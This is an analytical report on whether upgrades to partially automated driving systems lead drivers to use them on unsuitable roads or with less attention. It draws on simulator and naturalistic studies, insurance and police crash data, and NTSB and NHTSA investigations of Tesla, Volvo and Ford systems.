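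### Telling people about a system's limits

If people use a system outside its tested conditions because they misunderstand it, a clear description of its limits should reduce such use. Marberger (2007) tested this in a simulator for *Nutzerseitiger Fehlgebrauch von Fahrerassistenzsystemen*, a German report on the misuse of driver assistance. Thirty people drove with and without three systems: a collision warning, a blind-spot warning and a curve-speed assistant. One group of ten read only how to operate them. A second group also read that the driver remained responsible, and saw a reminder on the screen each time they switched a system on. The third group got all of this plus a detailed account of what each system could not do.

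With the collision warning on, drivers' average speed in fog rose from 94.5 to 102.8 km/h. Marberger classed expecting the warning to work in poor visibility as a misunderstanding, so drivers sped up where they had the least reason to rely on it. With the blind-spot warning, drivers changed lanes about 22 times per drive in clear conditions, up from 16. The curve-speed assistant had no significant effect.

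The fuller descriptions made no measurable difference to these reactions. The group with the shortest description drove slowest in clear conditions, but it did so both with and without the collision warning, so the description probably wasn't the cause. Fuller descriptions also didn't reliably improve people's understanding. Before the drive, seven of the ten people with the fullest description had a safety-critical misconception about the collision warning, compared with four of the ten with the shortest. After the drive, two people with the fullest description had such a misconception about the blind-spot warning, compared with six with the shortest. With groups of ten, neither difference is statistically significant. The experiment makes a large benefit from written warnings unlikely, but it could easily have missed a modest one.

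Training may affect drivers more than a written description does. In an experiment on public roads and a test track in Virginia, researchers gave some drivers training that matched what their car could do and others training that did not. On public roads, the training affected how engaged the drivers were, whatever the car's actual abilities. This suggests that a misleading sales pitch could change behaviour without any upgrade. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020) describes an experiment on whether small differences in marketing and training materials change what people expect of a partially automated car. Expectations do not fully determine use, since a driver may know that a system is meant for motorways and still switch it on elsewhere.

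For training to work, people also have to take it. In an experiment by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026), an American research charity, volunteers drove a Ford Mustang Mach-E with partial automation along a 107-mile route. Half could watch a training video while parked, and half could play short interactive training messages at set points along the way. Nobody told them they had to use either. The study's purpose was to measure how much they engaged with the material, using cameras and a survey. It was not designed to show whether training changes where people use the system, since both groups had training available and the researchers chose the route.

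### Who chose where to use the system

These experiments give fairly good evidence that people may monitor less closely when a system does more for them, although the Salt Lake City and VDA results show that this is not inevitable. They provide much less evidence on whether people take an improved system into new settings, because the participants rarely had that choice. Passengers largely set the routes in Munich, and researchers set them on the test tracks and in the simulator. The Ohio commuters chose their own roads, but drivers don't switch anti-lock brakes on for particular roads. In Marberger's experiment, the simulator put participants in fog, so the result shows only how they behaved there, not whether they would have chosen to use the system in fog.

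Researchers can directly study how drivers decide when to activate automation. In *Training for the safe activation of AVs matters*, Merriman, Revell and Plant report a simulator experiment that compared drivers who had training meant to improve these decisions with drivers who did not. A similar experiment could test an upgrade by giving some drivers the old version of a system and others the new one, and letting both groups choose whether to use it on several kinds of road.

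A carmaker could run a more realistic trial by sending a software update to a randomly chosen half of its cars first. If owners with the update used the system for a larger share of their miles on untested roads than owners without it, the update would be the likely cause. The trial would need many cars, because drivers differ widely in how often they use automation, and enough time for the novelty to wear off.

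## Studies of everyday driving before and after an upgrade

The Volvo study came close to such a trial by accident. While IIHS and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were lending S90s to volunteers for four weeks each, a dealer updated the cars' software during routine maintenance, without a request from the researchers. The version each volunteer drove therefore depended on when they had the car rather than on random assignment.

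### The S90 update

Pilot Assist's share of motorway miles rose from 11 to 20 per cent, but drivers may have previously used adaptive cruise control for some of those added miles, since the S90 also offers it without steering assistance. IIHS reports that the share driven with cruise control alone fell from 11 to 8 per cent, so the share driven with either system rose less, from 22 to 28 per cent.

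*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) describes what appears to be the same update in more detail. Before June 2017, Pilot Assist often stopped steering in tunnels, on sharp curves and where lane lines disappeared at exits. After the update, a researcher who knew the cars drove about 60 miles of motorway where this used to happen, and the system stayed available almost throughout. The update therefore let the system steer in more places, at least on motorways. Lane lines also disappear at many junctions, so the new version might keep steering through more of those too, but the test drive did not cover such roads.

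This could have raised recorded use even if drivers switched the system on as before, because it dropped out less often. The effect is probably small, since the system was on but inactive for only 0.7 per cent of driving time across all the drivers in the 2024 analysis.

That analysis covers 29 drivers, split into three groups because the cars received a second update in July 2018. The table gives shares of motorway driving time, calculated from the hours Reagan and colleagues list. Distraction here means using a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming, reading or handling objects.

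| | Before the updates | After the first update | After both updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Hours analysed | 35.6 | 28.9 | 74.3 |
| Time with adaptive cruise control alone | 9% | 7% | 21% |
| Time with Pilot Assist | 7% | 10% | 35% |
| Distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Distracted when driving manually, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
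| Distracted when driving manually, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |

The first update made much less difference in the 2024 data than in the 2019 figures. Drivers used one system or the other for about 17 per cent of the time before the update and 18 per cent after, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that the update had little influence on use, but their test counted both systems together, so it would have missed drivers who switched from cruise control to Pilot Assist. The two analyses also used different measures, miles in 2019 and hours of usable video at over 25 mph in 2024. The 2024 data include only about three hours of Pilot Assist in each of the first two groups, too little to confirm or rule out the doubling that Reagan and colleagues reported in 2019.

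Use of the system rose sharply in the third group, but the researchers had changed more than the software. They now recruited people who drove at least 100 miles a week on highways. They had also changed the training, which stressed the system's limits and where to use it for the first two groups. The third group instead heard about its benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate it. The second update mainly made the warnings to hold the wheel more insistent, which seems unlikely to have tripled use of the system.

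None of this shows whether the first update led drivers to use Pilot Assist on less suitable roads. The 2024 analysis covers only motorways and similar roads, so it doesn't include the missing figure for other main roads before the update. Some of the later driving on those roads may also have followed the instructions. *Rinse and repeat* reports that the manual recommended Pilot Assist for highways and "other limited-access roads", but a version of the S90 manual on Volvo's website says "other major roads".

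The Range Rover Evoque, the other car in the 2019 study, had adaptive cruise control but no lane centring. Its drivers used cruise control for 7 per cent of their miles on main roads other than motorways, and one driver used it for 41 per cent. Drivers evidently use simpler systems on these roads too, so some of the S90 drivers' use there was probably unrelated to the update.

### Attention over four weeks

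Drivers in the first two S90 groups were less distracted with Pilot Assist than when driving manually during their first two weeks, but more distracted with it during the next two weeks. This suggests that they grew complacent as they got used to the system. The same pattern appeared before and after the first update, so the new software does not seem to have caused it.

These percentages are based on very little driving. The ten drivers in the second group used Pilot Assist for a combined total of only about 36 minutes in weeks three and four. The 24.7 per cent in the table therefore represents about nine minutes of distraction, and a single long distraction by one driver could have changed it considerably.

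The results for steering are more encouraging. In the group that drove before the updates, the share of Pilot Assist time with both hands off the wheel rose from 0.5 to 6.2 per cent over the month. The group that drove after the updates almost never took both hands off the wheel. Volvo told the researchers that the updates let drivers steer more themselves before the lane centring cut out, which was meant to keep them involved. An upgrade can extend what a system can do and also give people a reason to stay engaged, although ten drivers are too few to show that this one did.

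Two larger studies found fewer signs of distraction. In NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* (2018), 120 drivers covered 70,384 miles with automated speed control and steering both active, and their use of these features was not related to how often they did other tasks. *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet* (2024), from Virginia Tech, analysed 47 vehicles and found no sizeable differences between driving with Level 2 features and driving in general. Together with the Salt Lake City results, these studies make it doubtful that partial automation distracts drivers in every case, though it may well distract some drivers using some systems.

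### Which roads drivers choose

Stapel, Happee and colleagues at Delft University of Technology gave instrumented cars to people who had never used driving automation (*Exploring the usage of supervised driving automation in naturalistic conditions*, 2022). The participants drove for a month without automation, then used it as they wished. On highways, Tesla drivers had Level 2 automation on for 63 per cent of the time and BMW drivers for 57 per cent. On roads with speed limits below 70 km/h, it was on for under 8 per cent of the time, and use in towns was occasional.

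Participants' use of the automation changed little over the first 12 weeks it was available. Any drift onto harder roads as people gained confidence was too slow to appear in that time. The participants used the automation heavily in stop-and-go highway traffic, whereas the drivers around Salt Lake City tended to turn it off when traffic was heavy. Whether drivers prefer easy conditions may therefore depend on what their particular system does well.

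Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, cites several other field studies in which drivers used partial automation far more on motorways than elsewhere, even when the car also allowed it on other roads. In the 2019 study, though, individual drivers had Pilot Assist on for anywhere from 0.2 to 65 per cent of their motorway miles.

A low rate of use on unsuitable roads can add up to a substantial share of all use. If someone with the updated S90 drives equal distances on motorways and other main roads, and uses Pilot Assist at the average rates of 20 and 11 per cent, about 35 per cent of their automated miles will be on the other main roads. For a driver in the Delft study who spent equal time on highways and on roads with limits below 70 km/h, the corresponding share would be at most about 12 per cent. These shares correspond to *q* in the formula for the overall failure rate,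 although some of the roads may be suitable. They also depend on where people drive, so an upgrade that changes nobody's habits will produce more untested use among people who seldom take the motorway.

### Misuse in near-crashes and other dangerous moments

A Virginia Tech study, *Real-World Use of Automated Driving Systems and their Safety Consequences* (2020), followed 50 people driving their own partly automated cars for 12 months. It identified 235 safety-critical events, which in such research usually means crashes, near-crashes and similar conflicts. The automation was in use during 47 of them. Drivers were misusing it in 57 per cent of those 47 events (about 27), and in 13 per cent the system neither reacted nor warned the driver.

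The researchers found misuse in 57 per cent of events they had selected because something went wrong. People looking at a phone are more likely to end up in such events, so the figure does not show how often drivers misuse the automation in general. To judge how much misuse adds to the danger, we also need to know how common it is when nothing goes wrong. If drivers misused the system in 57 per cent of ordinary automated driving too, the events would be no evidence that misuse was dangerous. If they misused it in 20 per cent, such events would be about five times as frequent with misuse as without it.

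The 47 events out of 235 also need to be compared with the share of driving done with the automation on. If that share was a fifth, events were as frequent with the automation as without it. Even then, the comparison would make manual driving look worse than it is if people used the automation mainly on easy roads.

The study also counted doing other tasks and taking both hands off the wheel as misuse, along with using the system away from highways. The 57 per cent figure therefore doesn't show how many events happened on roads the system wasn't designed for, and some drivers might have been doing other tasks without automation too.

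### How drivers adapt to reminders

Level 2 systems depend on an attentive driver, so many cars remind drivers to hold the wheel or watch the road. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes how 14 people new to partial automation responded to these reminders during a month with a 2020 Tesla Model 3. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot measured attention only by the force on the steering wheel. If it detected no hands, it showed a message. If the driver still didn't respond, it sounded increasingly urgent alarms, then slowed the car to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

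The volunteers drove just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. In about half of them, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26 per cent and the rate of escalations fell by 64 per cent. Drivers had learned how long they could wait and how to stop the warnings by nudging the wheel.

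A maker that counted only escalations would have seen a large improvement. Yet around the alerts, drivers looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often as the month went on. The researchers examined only the alerts and the ten seconds on either side, so they did not measure how attention changed during the rest of the drive. Only 72 warnings escalated, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the percentage for escalations is less certain than the one for initial reminders. Still, these drivers moved further from the attentive driving that Level 2 requires, even though the system had not been upgraded and alerts were reminding them to pay attention.

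### What owners say they are comfortable with

IIHS also surveyed about 600 owners who regularly used one of three systems, about 200 for each. Its *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports that 53 per cent of Cadillac Super Cruise users, 42 per cent of Tesla Autopilot users and 12 per cent of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving.

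Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, but differences in owners and marketing make it hard to tell whether greater autonomy produces greater over-reliance. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, while Autopilot owners tended to be younger. Men were the majority of Super Cruise and Autopilot owners but not of ProPILOT owners. Cadillac's advertisements showed drivers clapping along to a song, while the name "ProPILOT Assist" suggests a helper. People who wanted a car that drives itself may also have chosen the system that seemed closest to self-driving.

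The survey measured attitudes among frequent users, who are likely to trust automation more than owners who tried it and stopped using it. Their comfort with it does not necessarily make them inattentive, since Super Cruise, like the hands-free systems in VDA's research, monitors where drivers are looking.

### Crash and insurance records

If out-of-domain use or inattention does much damage, it should eventually appear in crash records. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an affiliate of IIHS, looked for effects of partial automation in claims data from insurers covering 85 per cent of private passenger vehicles in the United States. IIHS (2024) reports that Nissan Rogues from 2017–19 with collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8 per cent fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Adding ProPILOT Assist brought no further reduction. BMWs from 2013–17 likewise showed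 no significant benefit from partial automation beyond that of their other safety features.

The claims did not record the road type or whether the automation was on, and many involved low-speed bumps that the automation could hardly have prevented. Cicchino therefore used police reports from 17 states to study the same models on motorways. She counted only crashes in which a car hit the one ahead or drifted out of its lane, because partial automation might prevent these.

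Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had fewer crashes, but the system may not be the reason. They ran into the vehicle ahead 26 per cent less often than Rogues with emergency braking alone, and they had 25 per cent fewer lane-departure crashes than Rogues with lane-departure prevention alone. When Cicchino made the same comparisons on other roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers seldom use the system and its steering works only behind another vehicle, the reductions were even larger, at 43 and 31 per cent. Because the system is mostly off on those roads, something else about the cars or their owners probably explains the reductions there.

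Headlights are one possible explanation for the difference in lane-departure crashes. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better headlights, and the difference was greatest in the dark. Earlier IIHS research found that better-rated headlights cut single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15 per cent. Buyers who paid for the optional system may also have driven more carefully or on different roads.

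Cicchino left crashes into the vehicle ahead out of the BMW analysis because the cars with partial automation also had a more capable emergency brake. On motorways, BMWs with partial automation had a lane-departure crash rate 11 per cent lower than those with lane-departure prevention alone, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 32 per cent lower to 17 per cent higher. If drivers had the system on for a fifth of their motorway miles, halving the rate of these crashes while it was on would lower their overall motorway rate by only 10 per cent, and raising it by half would increase the overall rate by 10 per cent. The BMW data are compatible with either effect.

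These studies give good reason to doubt makers' safety claims for early partial automation, but they are a weak test of whether using it on unsuitable roads causes harm. Cars with automation crashed less in Cicchino's low-speed comparison, but differences in headlights and owners could hide some harm. She also excluded collisions with crossing traffic, which Pilot Assist and similar systems are poorly equipped to avoid. Neither of her comparisons covers main roads with junctions and limits above 35 mph, where misplaced confidence in the system could be most dangerous.

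### Systems that work on city streets

The Rogues and BMWs in these studies had early systems. Carmakers have since begun selling partial automation that changes lanes and handles junctions with traffic lights. Using such a system in town may be within its tested conditions, but only if the driver pays attention. Reagan and colleagues cite interviews with Tesla owners who used Autopilot or the more capable Full Self-Driving. Some of these owners had defeated the car's sensors to avoid reminders to steer. Studies of these newer systems will need to record what drivers are doing as well as where they are.

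Driverless taxis are easier to assess because their operator knows when and where the software is driving. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* compares about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places, and reports that Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower. This result doesn't apply to Level 2 cars, whose safety depends partly on a driver who may have stopped watching. A similar comparison would be possible if makers of Level 2 cars released records of the miles driven with the system on and off, by road type and software version.

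## Crash investigations of partly automated cars

Crash investigators can often determine whether a car was steering itself, which insurance claims rarely show. They can also establish the car's speed, the type of road and what the driver was doing. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected crashes and makes nonbinding recommendations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates cars and can order recalls.

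### The Williston crash

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph on a highway with a 65 mph limit near Williston, Florida. An oncoming lorry turned left across its path. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off the roof, and the driver died. Autopilot, Tesla's combination of adaptive cruise control and a steering feature called Autosteer, was on. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), neither the car nor the driver braked.

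The highway, US-27A, has four lanes and a central median, but side roads cross it. Tesla stated in its manual that Autosteer was for roads that drivers enter and leave by ramps, and the system could not detect crossing traffic. Drivers could still switch it on wherever the lane markings were good enough. Christopher Hart, a member of the board, noted that another warning in the manual mentioned "highways", a term that arguably includes US-27A. He added that few owners read the manual, and that those impressed by their car may test its limits.

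Tesla's software already treated types of road differently. On an undivided road that the driver took earlier in the trip, it capped his speed at 5 mph over the limit. It classed US-27A as a "preferred" road, where it allowed up to 90 mph. Tesla could therefore have restricted Autopilot by road, but a restriction based on these categories would still have allowed it at the crash site. Excluding the crash site would have required a map that also recorded whether other roads crossed the highway.

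Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It showed him seven visual warnings, six of which progressed to a chime. The NTSB attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and to the car driver's inattention due to over-reliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed by allowing him to be inattentive for long periods and to use the system contrary to the manual.

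Tesla had released Autosteer in October 2015 as a software update, so many owners received it in cars they already had. The update extended the cars' capabilities, but the crash does not show that it changed where the driver used automation. The data Tesla gave investigators went back only 42 hours, too short a period to compare his habits before and after the update.

### Tesla's reply to the 2017 recommendations

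In September 2017, the NTSB asked six makers of Level 2 systems (Tesla, Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo) to add safeguards that would limit each system's use to the conditions it was designed for. The board also asked them to find better ways to sense whether drivers were paying attention, and it asked NHTSA to develop a way to check that makers had added the safeguards.

Tesla had changed its warnings by then. From September 2016, a driver who triggered three alerts lost Autosteer for an hour or until the next restart. Drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

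Two more fatal crashes followed. In Mountain View, California, in March 2018, a Model X on Autopilot steered into a barrier where a motorway divided, while the driver was playing a game on his phone. In Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019, a Model 3 on Autopilot went under a lorry that was crossing a highway, in a crash similar to the one at Williston. The NTSB concluded that Tesla's failure to restrict the system to suitable conditions had contributed to the Delray Beach crash. Tesla told the board that such limits do not apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them.

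Tesla's position has some basis, because the driver of a Level 2 car has to watch the road anyway and can see a junction coming. But this position assumes that drivers know which hazards the system cannot detect and are looking when one appears. Tesla also didn't leave every such decision to the driver, since its software set different maximum speeds for different roads.

The NTSB rates five of the six makers' replies to its recommendation about sensing drivers' attention as acceptable and one, Tesla's, as unacceptable. All six cases were still open in 2026, so an acceptable reply does not mean that the maker has finished the work. Ford and General Motors, which were not among the six, limited hands-free driving to mapped roads. General Motors did this with its Super Cruise system.

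### NHTSA's review of 956 crashes

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot after Teslas using it ran into emergency vehicles at the roadside. It closed the main investigation, EA22-002, in April 2024. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot was initially alleged to be in use.

| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
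|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip, for instance on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver apparently switched off the steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Evidence was inconclusive | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot was not fully on, or had nothing to do with the crash | 81 | 7 |
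| Other | 37 | 0 |

Of the 956 crashes it examined, NHTSA excluded 377 from its analysis because another vehicle was at fault, the evidence was inconclusive or Autopilot was not relevant. The excluded crashes included 15 of the 29 fatal ones. The agency therefore thought Autopilot had contributed to far fewer than 956 crashes.

The 211 frontal collisions provide the best evidence about attention. For 109 of them, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these collisions, and for more than ten seconds in 19 of those 59. A car at 70 mph covers about 155 metres in five seconds. In 82 per cent of the 135 incidents where investigators could check the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

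These figures make it very likely that most of the drivers were not watching the road. They do not show that Autopilot made them inattentive, because drivers of cars without automation also hit things they had time to see. The sample also leaves out every case in which a driver looked up and braked in time.

NHTSA compared Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" because it combined a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with few limits on its use. Each problem makes the other more serious. If a system can run on almost any road, its driver will meet hazards it cannot handle and needs to be watching for them. If it runs only on motorways, an inattentive driver avoids some of those hazards, such as a lorry turning across the lanes. Autopilot let drivers use it on roads with junctions while checking their attention mainly by the force on the steering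 wheel, and the drivers in these crashes had satisfied its checks.

NHTSA also criticized Autopilot for resisting when drivers tried to adjust the steering and then switching the steering assistance off. The other systems it tested paused and resumed by themselves, so drivers had less reason to avoid steering. The agency also thought the name "Autopilot" could lead people to trust the system too much, whereas other makers use words such as "assist".

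NHTSA does not break down the 211 collisions by road type, so the number that happened where Autopilot was not supposed to be used cannot be determined from its analysis. At least one closely resembled the Williston crash. In July 2023, a Model Y hit the side of a lorry turning across a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia, and the driver would have had time to avoid it. In March 2023, another Model Y, travelling at highway speed, hit a child getting off a school bus in North Carolina.

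### The recall and the crashes that followed

In December 2023, after meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled all its models with Autopilot, about 2 million vehicles in the United States. In its filing for recall 23V-838, Tesla accepted that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists its five parts.

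One part made the attention checks stricter when a car using Autopilot off the highway approached traffic lights or stop signs, though drivers could still switch Autopilot on there. Another part suspended Autopilot for a week after driver inattention had forced the system to switch itself off three or five times, depending on whether the car had a cabin camera. Tesla also increased monitoring just after a driver switched Autopilot on, enlarged the text of its alerts, and offered a new way of activating the system that would make it more obvious when automatic steering had stopped. This new activation method was optional for existing owners, and NHTSA's testers found that a driver could turn the setting off while driving.

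By 25 April 2024, NHTSA knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Nine were frontal collisions, six involved a loss of grip and five followed an accidental override of the steering. That day the agency opened a new inquiry, RQ24-009, into whether the recall had worked. According to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the inquiry's scope includes use "in environments the system is not designed for". Preliminary tests had added to the agency's doubts. With the cabin camera covered, testers found no difference in when the warnings began between the old and new software.

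The 20 crashes recorded after the recall do not show whether the update worked. Crashes of the same three types fell from about 17 a month (216 in roughly the year to August 2023) to between four and five a month, but the later count was preliminary and covered only cars that had received the new software. To compare the two periods properly, NHTSA also needed to know how far people had driven in each, so in its May 2024 letter it asked Tesla for the weekly miles driven with Autopilot on, with and without the update. It does not appear to have published a conclusion since.

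Those figures could show whether the update made Autopilot safer overall. Tesla would also have to break the miles down by road type to show whether the update reduced use on unsuitable roads.

### A jury's verdict against Tesla

In April 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot ran a red light and a stop sign in Florida at about 62 mph after its driver bent down to pick up his phone. It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend. *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, reports that a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible in August 2025 in what is known as the Benavides case. The jury awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against the company.

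Tesla argued at the trial that the driver had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. The driver testified that he had trusted the car to brake for obstacles. Both accounts can be true, in which case he was relying on the automation while preventing it from slowing the car.

Tesla appealed, and the appeal was still pending in July 2026. That month, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to about $129 million, three times the compensation. They argued that excessive damages discourage useful innovation and that the trial court had failed to apply Florida's legal cap. A jury's division of responsibility is a judgment about blame, not a measurement of how much an unsuitable road or a distracted driver adds to the risk of a crash.

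### BlueCruise and limits on only one mode

Unlike Tesla with Autopilot, Ford restricted where drivers could use part of its BlueCruise system. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes in early 2024 that killed three people. In both, a 2022 Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise switched on hit stationary cars on a motorway at night.

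BlueCruise has two modes. The hands-free mode works only on certain mapped motorways and at up to 80 mph. The hands-on mode works on any type of road and at up to 113 mph, as long as the lane markings are visible and the lane is wide and straight enough. If a driver in hands-free mode accelerates past 80 mph, the system switches to hands-on mode. The driver then has to hold the wheel, but can keep using the automation at a speed that the NTSB calls "clearly excessive".

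The board praised the geofence that limits hands-free driving to roads approved by Ford, because it does not depend on drivers following instructions. The board also warned that the other mode could start in "more challenging and potentially unsuitable conditions". But both crashes happened in hands-free mode on approved roads, so the geofence could not have prevented them even though it worked as intended.

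In San Antonio, Texas, the Ford was travelling at almost 75 mph, about 5 mph over the limit, when it hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane. The driver ahead had just swerved around the Honda. The Ford's driver was probably using the navigation screen, and had looked away from the road for between 14 and 20 of the 30 seconds before the crash. BlueCruise warned drivers only after they had looked away for five seconds without a break, so a short glance at the road restarted the count. Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, requires cars with its top rating to detect when a driver has looked away for a total of ten seconds in any 30. A car that met this requirement would probably have warned the driver.

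The Philadelphia crash happened in a work zone, where the speed limit had dropped from 55 to 45 mph. The Ford was travelling at 72 mph. Its driver had drunk alcohol and was probably looking at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators recreated her position in a similar car, the monitoring camera classified a driver looking at the phone as looking through the windscreen.

Hands-free BlueCruise did not switch off just because there were roadworks, although closed or narrowed lanes would usually switch it off. The lanes in this work zone were narrower than normal but within the system's limits. The car also had a feature that adjusts its speed to the posted limit, but BlueCruise could run without it, and the car's speed indicates that the feature was off. Even with the feature on, the driver could have chosen a setting that allowed 65 mph in the 45 mph zone.

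Ford had also programmed the adaptive cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow for a stationary vehicle unless the sensors had earlier detected that vehicle moving. At high speed, the sensors are more likely to mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and unnecessary braking is also dangerous. The manual does not mention this threshold. Automatic emergency braking is a separate system, but Ford told the NTSB that it did not expect current versions to respond reliably to a stationary car at high speed in the dark.

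Between 65 and 80 mph, a driver could therefore use hands-free BlueCruise on an approved road, within its speed limit, even though the car could not reliably stop for a stationary vehicle by itself. The operational design domain that Ford enforced included conditions that the whole system could not handle without an attentive driver. A lower maximum speed would have narrowed this gap, and the board recommended that federal guidelines base maximum speeds on what a car's safety systems can handle. In its six new recommendations, the board did not ask Ford to restrict the hands-required mode to particular roads.

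Both cars were running the software Ford had installed at the factory. These crashes are good evidence of how partial limits can fail, but neither followed an upgrade.

### Full Self-Driving and the Texas crash

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system that also works on city streets. NHTSA opened an inquiry into it in October 2024, after crashes in sun glare, fog and dust. It opened another in October 2025, after reports of cars running red lights and entering the wrong lane. A geofence would do little to prevent crashes like those in the first inquiry, because poor visibility can occur on any road.

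On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver said the car had been in self-driving mode. ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026) reports the NTSB's preliminary findings, published that July. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system was engaged, but the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car hit the house at over 70 mph, on a street with a 30 mph limit.

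Reuters' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (2026) adds that the findings support Tesla's argument that the driver's action caused the crash. So far, the case doesn't fit the claim that wider abilities lead people to use systems in untested and harmful ways. FSD is meant to work on residential streets, and nothing published suggests that the driver relied on it to control his speed. But the NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause, and NHTSA was also investigating.

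In its questions about Autopilot, NHTSA counted any crash in which the system had been on during the 30 seconds before it. The definition is sensible for collecting cases, since drivers often take over just before impact, but it also includes crashes that the automation did not cause.

The public often cannot tell which kind of crash has occurred. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver*, reports that a Model Y ran off an interstate in Missouri with driver assistance engaged, according to Tesla's redacted filing. Tesla intends Autopilot for this kind of road. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe further cases that November and raise the same problem of redacted federal records.

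### Unsuitable roads and inattentive drivers

A geofence can stop people from using a Level 2 system on unsuitable roads, but it doesn't stop a driver from looking at a phone on a suitable one, which is also out-of-domain use. The investigated crashes include examples of both.

| Crash | Type of road | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Unsuitable: side roads cross it | Inattentive, for unknown reasons |
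| Mountain View, 2018 | Suitable | Playing a game on a phone |
| Delray Beach, 2019 | Unsuitable: traffic crosses it | Did not react to the lorry |
| Benavides case, 2019 | Unsuitable: traffic light and stop sign | Reaching for a phone |
| San Antonio, 2024 | Suitable | Probably using the navigation screen |
| Philadelphia, 2024 | Suitable, but in a work zone | Impaired by alcohol, probably using a phone |
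| Katy, 2026 | Suitable for FSD | Pressing the accelerator |

Autopilot would not have been running in three of these seven crashes if Tesla had limited it to roads with entry and exit ramps. In all three, the driver was also not watching the road, so an effective attention check might have prevented them too. None of the seven involved an attentive driver who crashed only because the road was unsuitable. This may be because attentive drivers usually brake in time, and investigators seldom hear about their near-misses. These cases therefore cannot show how risky it is to use a system on an unsuitable road while watching carefully.

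Without automation, a driver must look up fairly often to steer, so the driver at Williston would probably have seen the lorry. But the impaired driver in Philadelphia might have crashed even without BlueCruise, perhaps sooner.

### How often, and compared with what

Crash investigations are most useful for tracing how permission to use a system leads to harm. The Williston investigation documented each step: the software allowed Autopilot on a road that the manual ruled out, the system could not detect crossing traffic, the driver barely touched the wheel, and neither the driver nor the car braked. This is strong evidence that out-of-domain use can contribute to a death. The later crashes at Delray Beach and Warrenton suggest that Williston was not a freak accident.

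Crash investigations alone cannot give a crash rate, however many there are, because they do not show how many miles people have driven with the system. Suppose a system is involved in 13 fatal collisions, and people driving themselves on the same roads would have 5 per billion miles. The system's rate is more than twice theirs if drivers have used it for one billion miles, but about half theirs if they have used it for five billion.

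The number of crashes is uncertain. Tesla receives automatic reports mostly from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of police-reported crashes. Ford's system did not transmit airbag deployment. The NTSB concluded that the federal database of Level 2 crashes probably does not show their full extent. A maker with better reporting may therefore appear to have more dangerous cars. This is one reason NHTSA did not rely on a simple comparison of crash rates between Tesla and its competitors.

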